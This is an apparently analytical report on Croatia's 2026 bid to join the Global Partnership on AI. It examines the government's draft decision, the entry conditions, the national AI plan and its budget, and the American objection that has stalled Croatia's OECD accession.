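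The absence of Bulgaria and Romania from the list makes a general requirement to join the partnership less likely, but does not rule one out. The list contains only members, so it would not show a pending application, and it is unclear whether either country has applied. A candidate might also leave a formal requirement until the end of the process, which none of the eight has reached.

Officials and news agencies tend to be explicit when they describe actual accession requirements, as with Croatia's second economic survey. When the Bulgarian cabinet approved an agreement on the OECD's privileges and immunities, BTA's *Cabinet Greenlights OECD Privileges Agreement Ahead of Paris Ministerial Council Meeting* called the signing "a necessary step" towards accession.

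In October 2025, three months before the GPAI decision, Habijan's ministry was taking amendments to five laws through the government, on the courts, criminal law, criminal procedure, the anti-corruption office and whistleblowers. Habijan said the changes were key to Croatia's OECD accession, according to Glas Hrvatske's *Government submits amendments to judicial laws for OECD accession*. The package included a new criminal offence of endangering life and property with an AI system.

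The OECD was only one reason for that package. The ministry's *Government session* says the main purpose of the changes to the Courts Act was to carry out the Hann-Invest judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The ministry also named OECD accession among the benefits. It was evidently willing to mention the OECD even when accession was only part of the motive, so its failure to do so in January 2026 is harder to dismiss.

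The explanation attached to the Croatian government's draft GPAI decision mentions the OECD repeatedly but never mentions Croatia's own OECD candidacy. If OECD accession had formally required joining GPAI, that would have been the obvious argument to put to the cabinet, and a stronger one than GPAI's general aims.

The text may leave out the OECD bid simply because its drafter saw no need to add the political background. Much of it closely follows GPAI's own web page, down to the email address for applicants, and the ministers would have known about the bid anyway. Still, the Government of Croatia's early 2026 slides for the National Council for Digital Transformation, *Nacionalno vijeće za digitalnu transformaciju*, give a similar impression, presenting GPAI as part of Croatia's place on the global map of AI, next to the summit in India and the national AI plan.

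New OECD members will probably have to apply to GPAI separately, since the automatic entry of 2024 appears to have been a one-off. Even if OECD membership did bring GPAI membership with it, that would happen after a country joined the OECD, so it would not be a condition of joining. Such a link would explain why people connect the two bodies.

Croatia's plans do not fit this idea very well either. The draft decision provides money for GPAI's annual fee, which only members outside the OECD pay. In December 2025, Plenković still expected to complete OECD accession within a year. If his government had believed that GPAI membership would then follow automatically, it would have had little reason to apply separately a month later and budget for the fee. But it may have wanted to take part sooner, or doubted that the OECD would admit Croatia on time.

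The claim that the OECD requires GPAI membership could also come from a simple confusion. GPAI requires applicants to adhere to the OECD AI Recommendation, and candidates for the OECD must take a position on the same Recommendation during accession. This overlap does not imply that OECD candidates must also join GPAI.

**A recommendation made during a review** fits the evidence best. Committees tailor their advice to each country, which would explain why Croatia applied while other candidates apparently did not need to. It would also explain how a GPAI requirement could have arisen after 2022 without a change to the roadmap. But the evidence is circumstantial. No such recommendation from the Digital Policy Committee appears to be public, and Croatia may have applied unprompted because officials thought, as Ivan did in Paris, that it would help their bid.

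The timing does not show whether Croatia had to join GPAI. If the Digital Policy Committee was among the 20 committees that Croatia had satisfied by December 2025, membership cannot have been a strict condition for a positive result, because Croatia was still outside GPAI then. If it was among the remaining five, the government may have applied to GPAI partly to help close that committee's review.

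Even then, the committee would have had good reason to ask Croatia only to apply, since a candidate can change its laws or send a letter of intent on its own but needs every existing member's consent to join GPAI.

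## The government's decision of January 2026

Croatia only had to email the OECD to start its application to GPAI. The draft decision that the ministry sent to the cabinet also included provisions accepting GPAI's values, appointing a national coordinator and setting out who would pay for membership.

### The cabinet session and the published text

The draft was the third item at the cabinet's 139th session, which most likely took place on Friday 23 January 2026. The Croatian government (Vlada Republike Hrvatske) published the draft with that date on the cover but left the session date blank. Cover dates seem to be a good guide to session dates. The 141st session was on Thursday 29 January, according to the Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Government of the Republic of Croatia Approves Participation of the Armed Forces* (2026), and the government's *Prijedlog plana usklađivanja zakonodavstva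 Republike Hrvatske s pravnom stečevinom Europske unije* (2026), a paper for that session, has the same date on its cover.

The only hint of a different date is a photo caption. *Plenković* (Ferenčić, 2026), a report of 23 January by the Croatian broadcaster HRT on an invitation from Donald Trump, includes a picture of the prime minister "at Thursday's cabinet session". The cabinet therefore probably met on 22 January as well. Sessions on consecutive days would not be surprising, because the cabinet meets often. The government's *Prijedlog plana zakonodavnih aktivnosti za 2026. godinu* (2026), a paper for the 145th session, is dated 5 February, only a week after the 141st.

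It is unclear whether the cabinet adopted the draft unchanged. The published document is a proposal, with blanks for the reference numbers of a final decision, and no adopted version appears to be public. In early February, the Croatian government stated in slides on digital policy that Croatia "is entering" GPAI. This makes approval almost certain but does not show the final wording, so the draft remains the best guide to what the cabinet decided.

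No remarks by ministers at the session seem to be on record either. Their only public comments on joining appear to be those the Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation published after Habijan's GPAI meeting, probably in February 2025.

The government's case for joining therefore rests on the explanatory note attached to the draft. The note does not mention Croatia. It describes GPAI in general terms and lists four areas of work: responsible AI, AI and climate change, AI in the response to pandemics, and data governance. This description largely reflects GPAI's early years, not its current plans. The note contains nothing on what Croatia would gain from membership or whether it met the entry conditions.

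### The six articles

In both Article I and Article II, the government consents to Croatia's joining GPAI, and Article II adds that Croatia would join as a full member. The word "full" makes a distinction, because GPAI's 2024 concept note also allows lesser forms of participation, such as observer status or an invitation for a minister to discuss a particular theme.

Under Article II, Croatia also accepts GPAI's values and aims, including the principles of the OECD AI Recommendation, in line with four declarations by GPAI's ministers:

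- Tokyo, November 2022
- New Delhi, December 2023
- New Delhi, July 2024
- Belgrade, December 2024

The two New Delhi texts are somewhat inconsistent, since the first promised an independent GPAI and the second announced the merger. The later text presumably prevails. In July 2024 the GPAI ministers also reaffirmed their commitment to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which the Croatian draft does not name. This reaffirmation adds little, since UNESCO's members, including Croatia, had already adopted the Recommendation in 2021.

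New members of the partnership must adhere to the OECD AI Recommendation itself, and Article II probably does not meet that requirement. In it, the government accepts the Recommendation's principles, which make up only half of the document, but does not authorise anyone to notify the OECD that Croatia adheres to the whole. Accepting the principles was once enough. According to the concept note, every country in the partnership at its launch had adhered either to the Recommendation or to principles that GPAI's old rules had copied from it word for word. Croatia would still meet the requirement if it has adhered to the Recommendation separately, for example during its OECD accession.

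Article III authorises the ministry to express Croatia's interest to the OECD Secretariat, submit the letter of intent and later fill in the application form. It sets no deadline for these steps.

Article IV makes the ministry the national coordinator for GPAI. The ministry nominates Croatian experts for the working groups, follows GPAI's international projects, and coordinates interested institutions, which may be public bodies, universities, companies or civil society groups. It can follow the projects and coordinate the institutions before Croatia is a member. It can choose the experts at its own discretion, because the article does not require an open call and does not set selection criteria or the number of experts.

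Under Article V, the ministry pays the annual dues from its part of the state budget. Other state bodies pay from their own budgets for the work of Croatia's representatives in GPAI and its working groups when the task falls within their remit. If Croatia sent someone to a project on medical data, the health ministry would presumably pay.

This arrangement works well enough for civil servants, but it is less clear who would pay for a professor or an engineer from a private company. GPAI draws many of its experts from universities and industry. The draft contains no estimate of these costs. They need not be large, since delegates can take part in Plenary meetings remotely.

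Under Article VI, the decision takes effect on the day the cabinet adopts it.

### The entry conditions and the dues

The OECD requires new members to "meet and sustain" three conditions:

1. The country is committed to the shared values in the OECD AI Recommendation and shows this by adhering to it.
2. It plays a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights, both at home and internationally.
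3. It is able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform GPAI's work.

It must also commit to paying dues of EUR 20,000 a year. The Croatian explanatory note gives the same sum and conditions, but its wording on adherence is looser. The sum does not appear in the articles of the decision, so the cabinet would not have to amend them if GPAI raised its dues.

Only adherence is easy to check, because a country has either done it or not. The OECD does not define a "proactive role" or say how many experts a country should be able to offer or how much they should know. Each member government can therefore apply its own standard when deciding whether to accept an applicant. This may help a small country like Croatia, since nobody can point to a threshold it has missed. But a government with other reasons for objecting could easily present them as doubts about whether the applicant meets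 the conditions.

The word "sustain" implies that a country should keep meeting the conditions after it joins. The OECD's published terms do not specify what would happen to a member that stopped doing so.

Croatia would probably pay the dues only temporarily, since the obligation should end if it joins the OECD. The government set no end date for the annual dues in Article V, so payments could continue if accession takes a long time.

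### From the letter of intent to membership

The OECD's procedure for admitting a country has six steps:

1. The country tells the OECD Secretariat by email that it is interested in joining. **Croatia's letter of intent completes this step.**
2. After a preliminary examination of that message, the OECD may invite the country to apply.
3. The country fills in the application form and explains how it meets the three conditions.
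4. The existing members receive the form exactly as the country submitted it.
5. The members decide by consensus. Under the concept note, they do this in the Plenary, either at a meeting or in writing between meetings.
6. The OECD invites the country to become a member, and the two sides formalise the membership by exchanging letters.

The Croatian explanatory note divides the process into two phases. The email makes up the first, and the second begins with the form.

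Even a well-prepared applicant has little control over how long the process takes. The OECD accepts expressions of interest at any time, but does not promise to invite the country to apply. It says that GPAI strives to consider applications in a timely fashion, but gives no deadline. Croatia could therefore spend months, or conceivably years, attending GPAI meetings by invitation before the members decide.

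The ministers on GPAI's Council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia at their February 2026 meeting (GPAI, 2026). The OECD's description of the procedure does not mention the Council's endorsement, so a country may be able to exchange letters without waiting for the next Council meeting.

### A step out of order in Article III

Article III of the Croatian draft has some of these steps in the wrong order. It authorises the ministry to fill in the application form after the letter of intent has been evaluated and the members have reached their consensus decision. In the OECD's procedure, the form comes before that decision. The explanatory note in the same document follows the OECD's order and explains that the form helps the members decide.

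Taken literally, Article III would stall the application, because the ministry could not fill in the form until the members had decided, and the members would be waiting for the form. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this. The drafter most likely confused the preliminary examination of Croatia's letter with the members' decision on membership. Alternatively, members may have an informal say before the OECD invites a country to apply, which would make the wording less odd. But the published procedure contains only one consensus decision, and it comes after the form.

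The mistake should do no harm in practice. The OECD will follow its own procedure whatever a Croatian cabinet decision contains, and Article III is evidently meant to let the ministry complete the form when the Secretariat asks for it. A cautious lawyer in the ministry might still want the cabinet to correct the sentence before then. If the adopted text differs from the draft, that sentence is the most obvious place for a change.

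### What Croatia has committed itself to

Assuming the cabinet adopted the draft unchanged, the immediate effects were small. The ministry gained the power to write to the OECD and became responsible for coordinating Croatia's part in GPAI. The government also stated that it accepts GPAI's values and the OECD's principles on AI. This is a political commitment, much like the declarations it refers to, and it did not change Croatian law or require any payment. The decision did not commit Croatia to applying, because Article III authorises the ministry to send the letter but does not require it to.

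Croatia would take on the more substantial commitments only on admission, when it would have to pay the annual dues and keep meeting the three conditions. It would owe nothing if the members never reached a consensus to admit it.

The draft authorises the ministry to send the letter of intent and fill in the form, but none of its six articles mentions the exchange of letters that would make Croatia a member. The government may consider its general consent in Articles I and II sufficient. Otherwise, the cabinet would have to discuss the matter again and decide who signs.

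It is also unclear whether parliament must confirm Croatia's membership, and the draft does not mention this. Under Croatia's constitution, parliament must confirm international treaties that commit the country financially. Dues of EUR 20,000 a year are a financial commitment, so the need for confirmation depends on whether the exchange of letters with the OECD counts as a treaty.

The government evidently does not treat joining the partnership as joining a treaty. The draft decision cites only Article 31(2) of the law on the government as its legal basis, and the cabinet consents to membership directly, without starting any further domestic procedure. On 30 June 2026, by contrast, the same ministry asked the cabinet for a decision "to initiate the procedure for joining" an actual treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime (Croatian Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital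 Transformation, *Croatia launches procedure to sign UN Convention against Cybercrime*, 2026).

The government's view is reasonable because GPAI has no founding treaty, and under its rules before the merger, membership created no legal obligations. A member of parliament could still argue that a written promise to pay an international organisation every year is an agreement that needs parliament's approval, and the answer might then depend heavily on the wording of the letters. Even without a separate vote, parliament would have some say over the dues, because it adopts the state budget from which the ministry would pay them.

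## Croatia's AI policy measured against the entry conditions

Adherence to the OECD AI Recommendation is the entry condition Croatia is currently most likely to fail, and the easiest to fix. Croatia can make a reasonable case that it meets the other two, which are to play a proactive role in responsible AI and to be able to nominate experts. Its case was stronger in December 2026 than in January, when the cabinet took up the application and the country still had no national AI plan.

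### Adherence to the AI Recommendation

Croatia had not adhered to the Recommendation in its own name by May 2024, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. On 22 May 2019, 36 OECD members and six other countries signed up. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) named Bulgaria, Cyprus and Croatia among the EU countries that had not. In December 2023 the OECD counted eight adherents from outside its membership: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Those eight, the 38 OECD members and the EU add up to the 47 adherents that the OECD counted in May 2024, so Croatia was not among them.

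The EU's adherence probably does not help Croatia meet GPAI's condition, because the condition concerns the country that applies. The OECD also counts the EU as an adherent separately from its member states, and Malta and Romania had each adhered on their own.

Croatia's OECD accession is a more plausible route. Croatia may well have accepted the Recommendation in its initial memorandum of October 2022, but a candidate that accepts an instrument this way mainly tells the OECD what it would do as a member. A candidate can adhere before becoming a member, as Peru and Romania, also candidates, had done by December 2023.

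The procedure need not take long. Saudi Arabia was not among the eight countries in December 2023, and the total for May 2024 implies that it had not adhered by then either. GPAI welcomed it as a member in February 2026, so if GPAI applied its own condition, Saudi Arabia must have adhered in the 21 months after May 2024.

If Croatia has still not adhered, doing so would require very little of it, since EU law already obliges it to do more on several of the same subjects. But the loose wording of the cabinet's draft decision could keep officials in Zagreb from noticing that Croatia has not adhered. A member government that wanted to object would then have a good reason to do so.

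In June 2026 a Croatian government website published a translation of OECD guidance on responsible AI (OECD, 2026). The guidance stems from a task that the OECD Council gave the Digital Policy Committee after the 2024 revision of the Recommendation. The translation is useful to Croatian companies, but it does not count as adherence to the Recommendation.

### Six years of drafting

The main evidence for a proactive role at home is the National Plan for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which Croatia began work on in 2020. The plan was still unfinished when the OECD surveyed EU governments in 2024 about their progress on the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI. According to the resulting country note, the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, Croatia relied in the meantime on the Digital Croatia Strategy 2032, from 2022, and a 2024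 roadmap towards the EU's digital targets for 2030. Both cover AI as one technology among many.

The OECD called this arrangement a robust framework. It listed AI projects in health care, air quality forecasting and self-driving vehicles, and a programme to teach AI in schools. It also found that Croatia had reported no AI initiatives for the public sector or farming, both priorities of the EU's plan. The note draws on what the government told the OECD, so it may have missed projects the government did not report.

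Drafting sped up in 2025, when an expert working group met for the first time on 27 May, according to the Ministry of Justice, Administration and Digital Transformation's *Workshop 'StartAI'* (2025). Habijan told the group that private companies had been very successful in developing AI and that it was "time for the state to support development and innovation", which was close to an admission that the state had fallen behind. By February 2026 the group had 128 members from 55 institutions, according to the Government of Croatia.

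That same month, Plenković announced that the plan would be adopted (Croatian government, *Digital transformation is the foundation of long-term development*, 2026). A draft appeared eight months later, on 16 October 2026, when Habijan presented it and opened a 30-day public consultation (Menčik, *Hrvatska planira uložiti 932 milijuna eura u umjetnu inteligenciju*, 2026). By then the group had 133 members and had held more than 80 meetings.

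On 25 November Ivan Lakoš, a ministry official, said that the consultation was over and that he expected the plan to be adopted soon, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Hrvatska planira uložiti gotovo milijardu eura u AI* (2026). Plenković and Habijan presented the plan at a national AI forum in Zagreb on 8 December. Press reports of the forum give no adoption date, and it is unclear whether the cabinet had formally adopted the plan by then.

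The first action plan, which turns the national plan into specific measures, was supposed to cover 2026 to 2028. Because of the delay, Croatia presented it when just over three weeks of 2026 were left.

The OECD's own database of AI policies could confuse a GPAI delegate about Croatia's plan. The entry *National Plan for the Development of AI* (2025), which a Croatian contact point added in July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated that December, states that the government is still working on the plan, but later refers to progress "since its adoption in late 2022". The most likely explanation is a mix-up with the Digital Croatia Strategy. The entry also puts the plan's budget at EUR 1 million a year, a tiny fraction of the government's current figure. Croatia would do well to have the entry corrected before the members consider its application.

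### What the plan contains

The national plan runs to 2032 and has four areas:

- skills and education
- infrastructure and data
- ethical and lawful use of AI
- research, innovation and the economy

These areas correspond fairly well to four of the OECD AI Recommendation's five recommendations to governments. The fifth, international co-operation, has no area of its own, although individual measures may deal with it. This overlap should make the GPAI application form easier to fill in.

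The plan is worth EUR 936.1 million in total, according to the Sarajevo broadcaster Federalna's *Hrvatska ulaže 936 milijuna eura u razvoj umjetne inteligencije* (2026). A little over half, EUR 498.6 million, is for research, innovation and business. The first action plan has 34 measures and a budget of EUR 386.1 million up to the end of 2028, or 41 per cent of the total. If spending starts in 2027, it will average about EUR 193 million a year through 2028 and roughly EUR 138 million a year from 2029 to 2032.

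The consultation seems to have changed little. The October draft had 33 measures, with EUR 382.1 million for the first action plan and EUR 932.1 million overall. The plan has since gained one measure and EUR 4 million, all of it in the period to 2028. The extra money may all be for the new measure, or it may be the net result of several changes. The training targets for 2028 stayed at 7,000 citizens, 10,000 teachers and 5,000 public servants.

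Federalna also reported the main targets for 2032:

| Indicator | Starting point | Target for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 15.19% | 40% |
| Firms that use AI in production | 8.9% | 30% |
| Citizens who use generative AI | 27.52% | 50% |
| Citizens with basic digital skills | 63.38% | 80% |

To reach the first target of 40 per cent, Croatia would need to raise the share of firms using AI by about four percentage points a year. Some of that growth would surely happen without a plan, since AI tools are getting better and firms elsewhere are adopting them. If Croatia reaches the target, it will be hard to tell how much the government contributed.

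For GPAI's purposes, a bigger problem is that all four targets measure use or skills, while the entry condition requires a proactive role in responsible AI, grounded in human rights. Croatia could meet all four with systems that discriminate against people or that nobody can explain. The plan does cover ethical and lawful use, and may include indicators for it, but ministers did not publicise any.

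The ministers' language is closer to GPAI's. In 2025 Habijan said that balancing innovation and growth against citizens' rights and data security was a key challenge. When he presented the draft in October 2026, he said that people must be at the centre of AI, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Habijan predstavio Nacionalni i akcijski plan za razvoj umjetne inteligencije* (2026). Croatia can quote such statements in its application form, but a few measurable commitments would make them more convincing.

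### How much of the money is new

The government's headline figures do not separate new national spending from EU funds and projects that are already under way. Past practice suggests that EU money will make up a large part of the total. The OECD lists the funding of some earlier AI and digital projects in Croatia:

- The schools programme, BrAIn, has EUR 15 million from the European Social Fund.
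- An upgrade of the state's cloud computing received EUR 35 million from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund.
- A network of hubs that help firms adopt digital technology had EUR 10 million, half from the European Commission and half from the same recovery fund.
- A competence centre for supercomputing had EUR 1.34 million, half of it national money.

BrAIn runs until 2029, so it overlaps with the first action plan. If the EUR 936.1 million includes projects like BrAIn, the additional effort is smaller than that figure. AmCham Croatia, which represents American and other international companies, has a paper on AI adoption with chapters on the national plan and on making better use of EU funds.

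Croatia's reliance on EU funding should not count against it in GPAI. The entry condition does not depend on where a government gets its money, and a well-run project on responsible AI is as valuable with European funding as without it. The reliance does affect how much of the plan will survive if EU funding shrinks, since the plan extends well into the EU's next budget period.

### The "softer" plan and its critics

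Habijan told the forum that the government had deliberately chosen a "softer" document because AI was advancing so fast. Such a document, he said, would be easier to adjust as the technology changed. Matanović (2026), in *Hrvatska za AI izdvaja 936 milijuna eura*, called this a rare admission for a government, because strategies usually read as if they would be valid for ever, and also observed that the softer document was not cheap.

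The minister has a point, since a detailed plan from 2020, when the drafting began, would have included little about generative AI and would have needed rewriting within three years. But a government can lower the targets in a flexible plan as easily as raise them, for instance when it is about to miss one. Much therefore depends on the action plan, which lists the responsible body, deadline and funding for each measure, details that parliament and the press can check.

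Flexibility also does not explain why the plan took six years. A government that expects to revise its plan has less reason to wait for a perfect text, and could have published a short first version in 2021 or 2022.

The plan does respond to one of the gaps that the OECD found. The best-known public-sector project is an assistant that Ericsson Nikola Tesla is developing for e-Građani, the state's online portal, which about 2.4 million people use. Citizens could ask, for example, what support they can get after the birth of a child, and the assistant would help them find the rules and the procedure. The government also wants AI to support the work of judicial officials. Responsible use will matter most in these areas, because a wrong answer could lead a family to miss out on benefits and a mistake in court could do far more serious harm.

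In 2025 State Secretary Ivan Crnčec said that Croatia wanted to show it did more than regulate, and that its public administration used 793 ICT solutions, according to the Ministry of Justice, Administration and Digital Transformation. ICT covers all information technology, and most of those systems probably do not involve AI.

There is less evidence on farming. At the forum, Plenković gave irrigation management as an example of what AI can do, but Federalna does not connect this with any particular Croatian project.

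### The AI factory

Croatia wants to build an AI factory, the EU's term for a powerful computing centre with specialists who help researchers and companies use it. The factory would be part of the European network run by EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. At the panel on 25 November, Hrvoje Meštrić of the Ministry of Science, Education and Youth said the government had set aside EUR 39 million. He warned that this would not be enough, because equipment prices were rising.

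Poslovni dnevnik reported that Croatia was still negotiating with EuroHPC and the European Commission about how to finance the factory and take part in it. The partners can form a consortium and settle Croatia's share of the computing time only after these talks. The talks have not produced an opening date, and delay is expensive because prices are rising.

Croatian researchers would benefit from the capacity. Ivan Marić, who heads the University of Zagreb's computing centre, SRCE, said at the same panel that the supercomputer Supek and the cloud platform Vrančić needed an upgrade, although the centre acquired them only in 2023. Supek can perform about 1.25 million billion calculations a second, and Vrančić has only 16 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in modern AI. This is adequate for many university projects but very little for training a large language model,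 and Croatia wants to develop its own in Croatian.

Croatia has also committed EUR 10 million to a consortium for a much larger European "gigafactory". Poland leads the consortium, and Hungary, Slovakia, Czechia and Lithuania are due to take part. The organisers expect private investors to join.

A shared public computing facility would help Croatia somewhat in meeting GPAI's conditions, because it is one way to follow the OECD's recommendation on access to computing power. But a supercomputer can be used for any kind of AI work, so the factory would strengthen Croatia's claim to a role in responsible AI only if it gave computing time and support to work such as safety testing or research on bias.

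### The EU AI Act

The AI Act required each member state to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Each state needs at least a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems. It is unclear how far Croatia has progressed. Regulators helped draft the national plan, and supervision would fit into its area on ethical and lawful use.

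Every EU country is legally required to set up these authorities, so Croatia could hardly present them in its GPAI application as a sign of a proactive role. If it had still not set them up more than a year after the deadline, however, GPAI members could reasonably doubt its commitment to responsible AI. The ministry's new criminal offence of endangering life and property with an AI system is better evidence of initiative.

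### A proactive role abroad

On 23 September 2026 the Croatian foreign ministry announced that Croatia had signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunities in New York. The United States, which launched the initiative, describes the statement as a basis for co-operation with strategic partners. It is for countries committed to secure supply chains and to rules that encourage growth and innovation, according to Novi list's *Hrvatska potpisala izjavu o prilikama u AI-ju, inicijativu predvođenu SAD-om* (2026).

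The signatories want to strengthen start-ups, researchers and the private sector. They also want to align American supply chains with those of the countries in Pax Silica, a wider initiative begun in late 2025 to secure critical minerals, chips and other supplies for AI development.

GPAI instead emphasizes advancing "human-centric and trustworthy AI", according to *About our work, partnerships and governance*. A government can support both without contradiction, since the OECD AI Principles also cover growth and the United States itself belongs to GPAI.

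The OECD Recommendation describes its five principles as complementary and says they should be considered as a whole, so a government that supports growth should also support privacy, non-discrimination and human oversight. Novi list reports only economic and strategic aims for the joint statement. Croatia's signature therefore shows that it is active in international AI policy, but is little evidence of whether it meets the human rights part of GPAI's condition.

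The United States was already blocking Croatia at the OECD, so Zagreb also had good reason to join an American initiative. It may have hoped that joining would quickly end the block, but the block was still in place in December.

Croatia's other international activity fits GPAI's aims better but is less substantial. Habijan went to a GPAI meeting and the Paris AI summit in early 2025, and a year later the Government of Croatia listed "active participation" in the AI summit in India. This activity mostly consists of attending events and signing documents. A sceptical member could argue that a proactive country starts initiatives, such as a joint project or a proposal for common standards. But few countries of Croatia's size do, and GPAI membership would give it more opportunities to do so.

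### Experts

Croatia should have little trouble meeting the third condition, which requires only that a country be able to nominate people who know enough about AI. The working group on the national plan alone included 133 people from public bodies, universities, companies, regulators and civil society. Not all of them will be AI specialists, but Croatia would not need to nominate that many people.

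Much of the academic expertise is in Zagreb and Rijeka. The University of Zagreb's Centre for Artificial Intelligence covers fields including machine learning, language processing, computer vision, robotics and bioinformatics. Another centre in Zagreb works on industrial and medical robots. The University of Rijeka has had a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity since 2020. The ministry could also draw on a database of Croatian research skills in AI and space technology, which the science ministry built partly to inform the national plan.

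CroAI, the Croatian AI association, has more than 300 members, including start-ups, larger firms and universities. At the December forum, Plenković named Infobip, Microblink, Verne, Daytona and Lexandro AI as Croatian companies that develop technology for the world market.

Croatia's pool of experts looks strongest in engineering, which would suit some of GPAI's current work, such as its analysis of AI agents. Croatia's experience with AI in health care and schools could also be useful. Experts for the planned study of AI in agriculture may be harder to find, because Croatia reported no initiatives in that field in 2024. Specialists in AI law and ethics are less visible among the research centres that the OECD lists, but the regulators and civil society groups in the working group could probably suggest some.

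It is unclear whether the ministry has chosen anyone, and Croatia could not make formal nominations until it joins. Naming a few likely candidates in the application form would still be sensible, because members could then judge actual people instead of a general assurance.

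## From February to December 2026: two applications waiting

In December 2026 Croatia's OECD bid was stalled, at least in part because the United States would not consent in one committee. Much less is known about the GPAI application, including whether the ministry sent the letter of intent.

### The GPAI application after the cabinet session

The government was optimistic when it said in its presentation of 6 February 2026 that Croatia "is entering" GPAI. The cabinet had taken up the draft decision only two weeks earlier, so Croatia is unlikely to have got further than the opening email. It had no realistic chance of being admitted alongside Malta and Saudi Arabia, which the GPAI Council welcomed as new members on 20 February.

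Croatia was still missing from the OECD's list of members at the start of July. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The ministry, which had no deadline, had not yet sent the letter.
- Croatia had sent the letter and was waiting for an invitation to apply, or for the members to consider its form.
- The members had approved Croatia at the Plenary in June, but the two sides had not yet exchanged the letters that complete the process.

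The third is the least likely, because it would have required Croatia to go through almost the whole procedure in five months.

It is also unclear whether GPAI admitted Croatia between July and December. GPAI had admitted only two countries in the two years after the merger, so Croatia was probably still not a member. But the members could have admitted it at a later Plenary meeting or in writing.

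If the ministry held back the application form for part of the year, it may have had good reason, because in early 2026 Croatia would have had to describe a national AI plan that did not yet exist. By mid-October it could at least have attached a draft with a budget and targets.

### How Serbia, Malta and Saudi Arabia got in

Serbia, Croatia's eastern neighbour, joined under easier rules. GPAI's ministers welcomed it in November 2022, when two thirds of them could overrule an objection. Serbia had not adhered to the OECD AI Recommendation by December 2023, so it evidently joined by accepting the copy of the Recommendation's principles in GPAI's own rules, a route Croatia can no longer use.

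Serbia is still an encouraging example of what a small country can do after joining GPAI. The partnership's ministers met in Belgrade in December 2024, only two years after Serbia became a member, even though it belongs to neither the EU nor the OECD.

Malta and Saudi Arabia are better guides to Croatia's chances, because both needed the consent of every member. It is unclear when either first wrote to the Secretariat, so we can give only a maximum length for their applications. The present procedure dates from the merger in July 2024, so neither can have spent more than about 19 months in it. For Serbia the limit is 29 months, the time between GPAI's founding and the Tokyo meeting. The actual waits may have been much shorter.

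If Croatia sent its letter immediately after the cabinet session, it had been waiting ten and a half months by 8 December. That is well within the maximum wait for Malta and Saudi Arabia, so the wait alone is no sign of a problem.

Adhering early to the Recommendation does not seem to speed up admission. Malta adhered well before Saudi Arabia apparently did, yet both became members at the same time. If Croatia has not yet adhered, that may not delay its admission much, as long as it adheres before the members decide.

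GPAI has tended to announce new members in groups at its ministerial meetings, with four in 2022 and two in 2026. The ministers met in February in both 2025 and 2026. If they keep to that schedule, early 2027 would be the next natural occasion to announce Croatia's membership.

Members appear favourable to applicants. According to GPAI's summary of the February meeting, the ministers noted growing interest in joining and called expansion on the basis of shared values "an important objective". The statement does not commit members to accepting any particular country, but a government that wanted to keep GPAI small would probably have resisted it.

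### The committee count

Far more is public about the OECD bid, mainly because the government regularly reports how many committees have finished with Croatia. The count has risen slowly since the American objection began:

| When reported | Committees closed | Subcommittees closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, after the trade committee postponed its vote | 19 of 25 | not given |
| 9 December 2025 | 20 of 25 | 25 of 26 |
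| 8 December 2026 | 21 of 25 | 26 of 26 |

Croatia completed reviews by one committee and one subcommittee in the year it was supposed to join. The figure of 272 aligned legal instruments is the government's own assessment, and the committees still reviewing Croatia may not fully agree with it. Even so, it is a big change from 2022, when Croatia was last among the six candidates.

Croatia Week's *Trump halts Croatia’s entry into OECD* reports that Croatia had closed discussions in 19 committees. Total Croatia News' *Donald Trump Blocks Croatian OECD Entry* reports that only 17 of the 19 had issued formal opinions, with those on trade and the environment outstanding. The government was therefore counting the trade committee among its successes although that committee had not voted.

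It is unclear whether the government still counted this way in December 2026. Oslobođenje wrote that procedures before four committees remained. If the trade committee is one of the four, American consent would leave three. If the government still includes the trade committee in the 21, at least five committees have not given a final opinion.

A committee may also be open for harmless reasons. For example, Croatia cannot finish early with the Working Group on Bribery, however well it prepares. Settling any of this requires a list of the open committees.

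Romania's progress suggests that the number of completed reviews may matter little while the objection lasts. In 2025 the Croatian government said it had completed "far more" committee reviews than any other candidate. By April 2026 Romania had completed 24 of its 25 reviews, according to Brussels Signal's *Romania nears OECD membership but its deficit is unwelcome in a club* (2026), and had clearly overtaken Croatia. But in late November Romania, too, was still waiting for the trade committee. If Romania had only one review left in April, it was almost certainly the trade committee's.

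### When the American objection began

The objection dates from March 2025, though coverage in the Croatian and Bosnian press in December 2026 could easily have made it seem new. Oslobođenje's headline called it a "new decision" by Washington, but the article traced it to that month, when the OECD's trade committee postponed its vote on Croatia.

The earlier reports support that date. Croatia Week reported that the committee had postponed a vote indefinitely, largely because of American objections, and put the count at 19 committees. Plenković announced the twentieth on 9 December 2025, so the postponement must have come before then. Croatia Week and Total Croatia News treated it as a new setback and linked it to Donald Trump, who had returned to the presidency in January 2025.

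The objection was therefore about ten months old when the cabinet took up the GPAI application. It cannot have been a reaction to that application or to anything else Croatia did in 2026.

The issue became prominent again because Bulgaria's ambassador to the EU, Rumen Aleksandrov, spoke publicly about it at a meeting of trade ministers in Brussels on 30 November 2026. He said the trade committee was still waiting for American consent for Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania. Večernji list reported that State Secretary Zdenko Lucić represented Croatia at the meeting and that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined part of it by video.

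Croatian media reported the story eight days later, and the government confirmed it. The main news on 8 December was confirmation that the problem had lasted 21 months and would probably make Croatia miss its target of joining by the end of the year.

### The Croatian explanation

In a written answer to Večernji list, the government said that EU countries were having difficulty in the accession process mostly because of trade relations between the EU and the United States. It named the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) as the responsible American agency, according to tportal's *Amerikanci blokiraju ulazak Hrvatske u OECD* (2026). Oslobođenje linked the trade dispute to the high tariffs Trump had imposed on European goods.

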